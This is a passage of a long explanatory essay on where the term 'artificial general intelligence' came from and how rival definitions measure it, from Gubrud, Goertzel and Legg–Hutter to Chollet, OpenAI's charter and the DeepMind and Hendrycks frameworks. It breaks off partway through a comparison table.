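# Whether AGI will be a single system or many, and why its definition keeps shifting

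## Where does the term "artificial general intelligence" come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, as opposed to skill at a single task. The leading AI laboratories name it as their goal, but there is no agreed definition or test. Some definitions require the full range of human mental abilities, others the capacity to do most paid work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither specified what he meant by it, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Two people came up with the term independently, about five years apart, and the first two definitions already had different requirements.

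### From thinking machines to chess programs

The founders of the field in the 1950s wanted much the same thing as artificial general intelligence, but they called it artificial intelligence. It is therefore understandable that *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, mistakenly dates the newer term to the mid-20th century. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for funding for ten people to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts,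 solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer.

The linguist Emily Bender is more critical of the proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the name "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start, a label for unrelated problems chosen to appeal to a funder, and that by using the word "conjecture", the four proposers avoided having to defend their assumption that intelligence is computable at all. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some of the scientists at Dartmouth would have preferred "complex information processing". The article suggests that people might be slower to see machines as human if AGI had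 a name that dry.

In 1970 Minsky was still predicting machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", but the programs of the period were nowhere near this. One of the best known, the General Problem Solver, split a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from peg to peg, and sums in which letters stand for digits. But the program learned nothing from solving them, which is why Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, deny that these were really general problems. The staff of Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, instead typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, as statements in formal logic. They produced a useful database but not a thinking machine.

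By then most researchers had moved to special-purpose programs, partly because the general problem had proved so hard, as the computer scientist Pei Wang recalled in a 2007 talk, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Programs that do one task or a small family of tasks, such as filtering spam, are called narrow AI. The most famous success of this approach was Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser uses the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but entirely narrow, to illustrate that a machine's level of ability is separate from its generality.

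### Gubrud's definition: a replacement for human brains

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper mainly about how molecular manufacturing could lead to war. Molecular manufacturing, which is still hypothetical, means building objects atom by atom with machines that can copy themselves. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for a conference on the subject and feared that the technology would start an arms race. A country whose weapons factories could double in number within hours would gain a decisive lead from a short head start, so its rivals would feel pressure to build first and perhaps to strike first.

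Gubrud's argument turned to AI because people limit the pace of war production. Soldiers and engineers get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight, and replacing them would remove that limit. Gubrud needed a term for AI that could do this, and defined it as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They must also be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. The definition doesn't require consciousness or any competence that the job doesn't call for.

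*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". This small omission makes the definition look like a statement about minds in general, when Gubrud was concerned with who or what does the work.

### Goertzel and Pennachin's definition: a mind that learns

Gubrud used the term in passing and it did not catch on. It later spread because of a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters on AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel explained that he thought this title too provocative because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg,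 who had earlier worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel found the phrase a bit flat but couldn't find a better one. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", would be an insulting name for a strong chess player like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the view that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel acknowledges that "artificial general intelligence" has weaknesses too, because no real intelligence is completely general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

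In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) define an AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". It can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new ones that it did not know about when it was built. In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and describe a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. They avoid "human-level" as a standard because, they argue, human ability varies so much from task to task that a human level is hard to define for a machine with a very different design.

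Gubrud's definition and the one in the book both require breadth and some ability to take in new knowledge, but some machines would satisfy only one of them. Suppose a machine could do every job in a factory or on a general's staff as well as a person could, but had no understanding of itself and acted only when ordered. It would fit Gubrud's definition. Obedience is even part of what frightened Gubrud, who foresaw a war machine that governments could set in motion "without delay or resistance". The same machine would not meet the 2007 definition, which requires self-understanding and self-control. Now suppose a machine had the independence of a bright ten-year-old and kept working out problems that its makers never foresaw. It could well meet the 2007 definition, which included no comparison with adult human skill, but it would not meet Gubrud's, because it could not do an adult's job such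 as running a mine.

So the term carried two ideas from early on. One is usefulness, meaning whether the machine can stand in for people. The other is what the machine itself is like, especially whether it can learn things nobody prepared it for.

### Did the term belittle other research?

Goertzel and Pennachin thought the belittling came from others. In the 1990s, during an AI winter (a period of low funding and low expectations), anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked ridicule. "People thought you were a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser. The book's preface opens with Minsky's complaint, made thirty years after his prediction about Shakespeare and office politics, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Mitchell also describes the new term as an attempt to get back to the original goal.

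Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI research at the time. She told Scientific American that "AGI" was "a pejorative". It arbitrarily divided the field into people with a serious aim and everyone else, whose more limited projects now looked frivolous. Many of those projects, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the whole field.

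Much in the book supports the complaint. Goertzel and Pennachin contrast their subject with "run-of-the-mill" AI research, and they state in the opening chapter that AGI, not narrow AI, should be the field's main business. They also call narrow AI very valuable, and Goertzel dropped the term "Real AI" to avoid giving offense. But their argument needed the contrast. They held that solving small problems in isolation contributes less to general intelligence than most researchers believed, because the best way to build one piece of a mind by itself is often a poor way to build it as part of a whole.

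Later events have cast doubt on that argument. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what looks like a very narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, yet they can do many things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that this task is special because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. If he is right, the line between narrow and general work was never as clear as the term implied, which supports Bryson's objection.

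### Models, systems and agents

In 2007, AGI was a research ambition with no associated product. People now argue about AGI in relation to software they use every day, and they need slightly more exact terms to do so.

A model is a trained network, an enormous set of numbers that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. If someone asks a bare model when the next train to Lyon leaves, it can only produce something plausible from its training data, which doesn't contain today's timetable. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. In this case, it would look up the current timetable and pass it to the model with the question. The model and harness together make up the system, which is what people use, such as a chatbot app on a phone.

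An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. An agent told to book a trip for under 100 euros searches, compares prices, fills in the form, and starts again if the last cheap seat has gone. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or divide up the work. For example, one agent looks for trains, another looks for a hotel, and a third checks the total against the budget.

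A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Science News likens benchmarks to student exams, and the comparison is fair, since a good score on either may not mean much outside the test. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

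AI ability can also be jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In early 2025 Science News described models that could answer doctoral-level science questions but still miscount the r's in "strawberry". People are uneven too. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation. But we are used to the human pattern. A person who can answer doctoral-level questions can nearly always count letters, so an examiner who tests the harder skill learns something about the easier one. That inference is unsafe with a machine, so a definition of AGI has to state how much unevenness it allows.

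### One machine or many

The idea that general intelligence might belong to a group of machines is as old as the term. Gubrud noted that an artificial brain can be copied without repeating the twenty years of education a human brain needs. He imagined networked "armies" of these brains working on large problems, though each member would already be an AGI.

In their chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel write that nearly all AI research treats a mind as the property of a single organism or computer, which social psychologists have long regarded as only an approximation. One of their examples of a group-based alternative is a method modelled on ant colonies that looks for a short route through a set of cities. Each simulated ant visits every city, choosing the next one partly at random and partly by how much scent earlier ants have left on the road there. It then leaves its own scent along its route,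 with more scent for a shorter route. Over many rounds, the better roads attract more ants, and the group finds good routes even though each ant follows a very simple rule. Finding routes is a narrow task, so the example leaves open whether a group could be generally intelligent when none of its members is.

So two questions about AGI remain open: what a machine must be able to do to qualify, and whether the first thing to qualify will be one system or many working together. Answering the first requires taking some position on the second, because anyone defining AGI has to specify whether they are measuring a bare model, a system with its harness and tools, or a whole network of agents. The choice matters because a network might pass a test that each of its members would fail.

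## Can general intelligence be defined without comparing machines to people?

Goertzel and Pennachin avoided "human-level" as a standard, but their definition is too loose to score a machine by. In the same year, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which gives an exact definition that doesn't mention people. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They argued that the core of these is the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

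### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, whether a program, a rat or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent has to deal with. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine, like an animal being trained, may not understand instructions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

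The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

π is the agent and Υ, a capital upsilon, is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string nearly always has high complexity because no much shorter program will produce it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

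Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so they have to be weighted. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

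Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, because chess is a single environment and the machine is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer could run, gets the highest score. It considers every possible environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. The score doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, so a network of machines that acted as one would be scored in the same way as a single machine.

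### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so to measure complexity, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. A toy case with only three environments shows how much can depend on this choice. Agent A gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the other two, while agent B gets nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two.

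| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity and weight, machine 1 | Complexity and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 |
| **A's score** | | | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **B's score** | | | **0.375** | **0.75** |

On the first machine, agent A is more intelligent, scoring 0.5 to B's 0.375. On the second, which reverses the complexities, B is more intelligent, scoring 0.75 to A's 0.125, even though neither agent has changed.

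Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Changing the reference machine can alter complexities only by a limited number of bits, and they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. But two bits are enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case, and Hutter later helped to show that the problem is severe. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that with a suitable reference machine, any policy a computer can follow will score as close to the maximum as you like, and they called the measure "entirely subjective". For example, a policy of always answering "yes" can score close to the maximum if someone chooses a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent answers anything else, and then never gives any more reward. AIXI can score close to the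 minimum, because the environment with the most weight can punish exactly the moves that AIXI makes.

These machines are contrived, and nobody would pick one by accident. But excluding them requires a rule for which machines are natural, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no such rule in sight. So the formula removes people from the scoring, but somebody still has to make a choice that the mathematics doesn't settle.

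Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, when almost all environments are complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does look circular, since an agent that bets on simple explanations will do well on this measure partly because the weights make simple explanations true more often.

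The definition also has a practical problem, because nobody can compute K. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for a task, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this but reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians can't fully check whether a sequence meets their exact definition of randomness either, so they look for patterns that would suggest it isn't random. Similarly, a tester could try an agent on a large sample of environments, using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) approximates the measure because the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents.

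### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that this was the wrong thing to measure. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. Leaving out some detail, the contribution of each task is:

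skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution already built into the system, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond the simplest one that would have worked in training. Chollet illustrates this with a program that learns to label points on a line. In its training data, −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stored the old points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. Choosing the simplest rule that fits past data, as Occam's razor recommends, can therefore prepare a system poorly for new data. The full formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each by how much we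 value it.

Chollet doesn't think skill alone is enough to show intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a machine may have learned to play by a method that is no use for anything else.

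Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of card games and learn a new one until they play it equally well. Using invented numbers, both have a skill of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. The first program learns each lesson the first time, so its experience is 0.3, while the second needs each lesson three times, so its experience is 0.9. The first therefore scores (1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5, and the second scores (1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. Although they play equally well, the first is two and a half times as intelligent at this task by Chollet's definition. A third program, into which an engineer has typed the complete winning strategy, plays just as well. But it had nothing left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are both close to zero.

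Legg and Hutter would disagree about the third program if its skill were broad enough. They discuss a machine that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table, and would count it as highly intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments. They "simply do not care" whether it works efficiently. For Chollet, the intelligence would belong to whoever filled in the table. I don't think either side is simply wrong, since they want to know different things. An employer whose work never changes can ignore where a machine's skill came from, but the source matters to anyone who needs to predict how the machine will handle a problem nobody prepared it for. Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only valid one. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning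 is one manifestation of it.

This definition also relies on comparison with people, and Chollet argues that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". His formula measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. In practice, he recommends comparing systems with similar prior knowledge by how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill. For human-like intelligence, that means using tasks that people can learn and systems that start with roughly the knowledge people are born with. The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of this idea.

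François Chollet doesn't think human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, a remarkable range for a body that evolved on the savanna, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Our minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules.

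### Is any system truly general?

There is a mathematical argument that nothing could be generally intelligent. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when you average their results over every possible problem. Suppose two programs see the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and have to predict the next one. One predicts another 0, and the other predicts a 1. If all sequences are equally likely, each program is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Learning from the past helps only if some outcomes are more likely than others.

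Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) to argue that AGI is the wrong goal. They add that the more tasks a system with finite energy takes on, the less energy it has for each, and with infinitely many tasks each one's share falls to zero. In their view, people seem general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but computers play far better, so we call him good at chess only by comparison with other people.

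Their alternative goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this if it can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns. They don't expect a single model to do all this, and they favour specialist models, combined where necessary. In their example, one AI would work out how proteins fold and another would fold laundry.

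I find Goldfeder and colleagues' criticism of AGI more persuasive than their replacement for it. The energy argument depends on tasks having little in common, but what a system learns from one task can help with another. They grant this for tasks with a shared structure. They also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite machine could do well in every computable environment. But that definition is a scale with no pass mark, so a machine that fails in most environments gets a lower score.

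The new definition still depends on people. Human performance sets the level to beat, and beyond the human range a task counts only if it has "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. Chollet's objection also applies to speed of learning, since a system may learn fast because its makers built in most of the answer. And many people would call a system AGI if it could learn to beat humans at everything humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss this as a quarrel about a word, and they answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field.

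LeCun had already argued that human intelligence isn't general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They have a point, because no test could detect an ability that would take a million years to exercise.

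In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning unless the speaker also specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, what counts as success, and how much computing power, memory and time the system may use. Majumdar proves this with a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can meet the definition if only the first task ever comes up, but it fails if only the second does. The argument is nearly trivial, but it is correct and applies to most public claims about AGI. Majumdar calls predictions of AGI's arrival "category errors" when they omit these specifications.

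The paper's more dramatic results are less secure. Majumdar states that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks, more than 5% of the mix has to shift towards tasks it can't do, so a system that passes comfortably will still qualify after a small change. The proof of a related theorem, that no system can be robust against every kind of disturbance, works only if the definition allows no failures.

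Majumdar also argues that no program, including the system being judged, can always tell from a system's code whether it is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out such a procedure for every non-trivial question about what programs do. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets, so it doesn't automatically apply to them. Even if it did, people could still test a particular system on a sample of tasks.

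### Generality over the tasks of our world

One reply is that nobody needs a machine that can solve every conceivable problem. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies only if all environments count equally, and their formula weights them unequally. Chollet similarly argues that the laws of the universe make some problems far more common than others. Objects don't vanish when we look away, and what worked yesterday will often work today. A learner that assumes such regularities can succeed at an enormous range of tasks, though it would be helpless in a world without them.

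I think this reply refutes the objection to AGI based on the theorem. But making it means accepting Majumdar's main point, that a system is general only relative to some set of tasks, which somebody still has to choose. Physics narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Treating pneumonia and predicting the exact shape of a cloud in ten minutes are both tasks in our world, and no law of nature makes one more important than the other. Chollet acknowledges that the value of one range of tasks over another is subjective, and Goldfeder and colleagues use "utility" to make the same judgment.

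A definition can therefore avoid using human performance as the standard. It can include tasks that no human can do, and it can be used to rank two machines without comparing either to a person. Avoiding human judgment about which tasks matter is much harder. Legg and Hutter came closest. They weighted each task by the length of the shortest program that describes it, but the resulting score can't be computed and depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Definitions based on human abilities or human work explicitly depend on people.

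## What do definitions based on human abilities and human work require?

Most people who talk about AGI today have a human standard in mind but often don't say which humans or which activities they mean. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The main definitions start from either paid work or mental abilities.

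### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system therefore doesn't qualify if it needs a person to approve every step or only equals human workers, but it doesn't have to outperform them at all such work. OpenAI doesn't list the tasks, say which workers the system must outperform, mention cost or describe a test. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles that put less weight on AGI, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

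The word "most" needs a unit, such as wages or hours. If office work earned 60% of all wages but took up 40% of all working hours, a machine that did all of the office work and none of the rest would do most of the work measured by wages, but not measured by hours. It also matters whether physical work counts. On a plain reading it does, since nursing and bricklaying are economically valuable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is fairly weak evidence, since a company can drop a line of research without changing its goal.

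Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes OpenAI's charter to mean that for almost any job, you would rather hire an AI than a person. This is stricter than the charter's wording, because "almost any" is more than "most". It also makes cost relevant, since few employers would prefer a machine that did the job slightly better at ten times the price. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, loosen the definition instead. They keep "most economically valuable work" but accept performance equal to a human's, and they emphasise doing tasks over pursuing goals independently. A system that waited for instructions at every stage could therefore count as AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

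Sarma and colleagues also separate what machines can do from what people use them for. A machine might operate on patients better than any surgeon even if the law still required a human surgeon. Morris and colleagues think a definition should depend only on ability, because otherwise a legal dispute could delay the arrival of AGI.

Income is an even worse guide. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

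### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, which has five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
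| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Deep Blue is an Exceptional narrow system, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was only an Emerging general one. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

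According to Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" is the level that best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. It requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The ability to do physical tasks adds to a system's generality but isn't required. Autonomy isn't required either, and is rated on a separate scale that runs from no AI to a fully independent agent. People might build an AGI and choose to use it only as a consultant.

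Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. That makes sense if "outperform humans" means beating nearly everyone in each occupation, but the charter's wording could also mean outperforming the typical worker in each one. A system that was better than 60% of the skilled workers in every job would meet that second standard and would only be Competent.

The grid has no task list, and Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people have gaps too. They also say that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but a few such failures can't prove this if some gaps are acceptable. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a system can be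 more or less general, while the grid offers only "narrow" and "general". They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

### Tests of separate mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues do supply a task list, which they take from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different mental tests and looked at which results rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts human abilities into broad groups based on such results, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of mental skills. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

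| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
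| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly when a picture appears | 3% | 3% |
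| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's profile was very jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The standard is also higher than "well-educated" suggests, because a score of 100% requires mastery of every tested area, which few graduates have. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and economic value out of their definition. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost everything, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

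Anyone can grade a system by hand from their task descriptions, so two graders may reach different totals. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own framework centers on such a comparison. Testers give the system a broad set of private tasks, then give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and calculate what percentage of those people the system beats in each of ten faculties. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

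Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The full list of abilities includes controlling a body or a robot but leaves out touch and smell for now. Testers would also measure speed, but it doesn't count as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

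Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark for AGI. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence, so scoring above the median in all ten faculties seems to be the minimum they would accept. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to examine it further.

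Nobody could have carried out the whole protocol when Burnell and colleagues published it, because many of the tests didn't exist. The profiles in their paper are of imaginary systems. In March 2026 they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The other frameworks also lack published scores for newer models. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its machine scores from their original table. Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025 but kept chatbots from 2023 as their examples of Emerging AGI. The AGI Society found in September 2026 that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had no direct results for GPT-6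 Astra.

The 57% score therefore measures one model from 2025, GPT-5, and some of the most famous progress since then would not raise it. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 35 were in vision, speed and the three memory domains.

### Legg's minimal AGI

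Shane Legg, who worked on both DeepMind frameworks, also uses a simpler definition. A minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.

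Legg's proposed test first requires a system to complete a large collection of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then spend months looking for a weakness, and it qualifies only if they find none. Presumably only weaknesses that a typical person doesn't share would count, since few people could get through months of hostile questioning without showing a weakness.

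Minimal AGI requires less skill than Competent AGI but allows fewer gaps. A system could be a mediocre lawyer and still be a minimal AGI, because most people can't practise law. But a system that couldn't follow the plot of a film would fail, even if it were excellent at nearly everything else. Legg has also set a slightly higher standard, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that this wording is easier to satisfy than the one he and Legg had discussed in public a year before.

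The table compares the five definitions. For Burnell and colleagues' framework, it uses the profile above the median in all ten faculties.

| | OpenAI's charter | Competent AGI | AGI score of 100% | Above the median in ten faculties | Minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks | Ten domains of mental ability | Ten mental faculties | Cognitive tasks most people typically do |
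| **Comparison** | "Humans" | Adults with the relevant skill | A well-educated adult | Representative adults who finished upper secondary school | A typical person |
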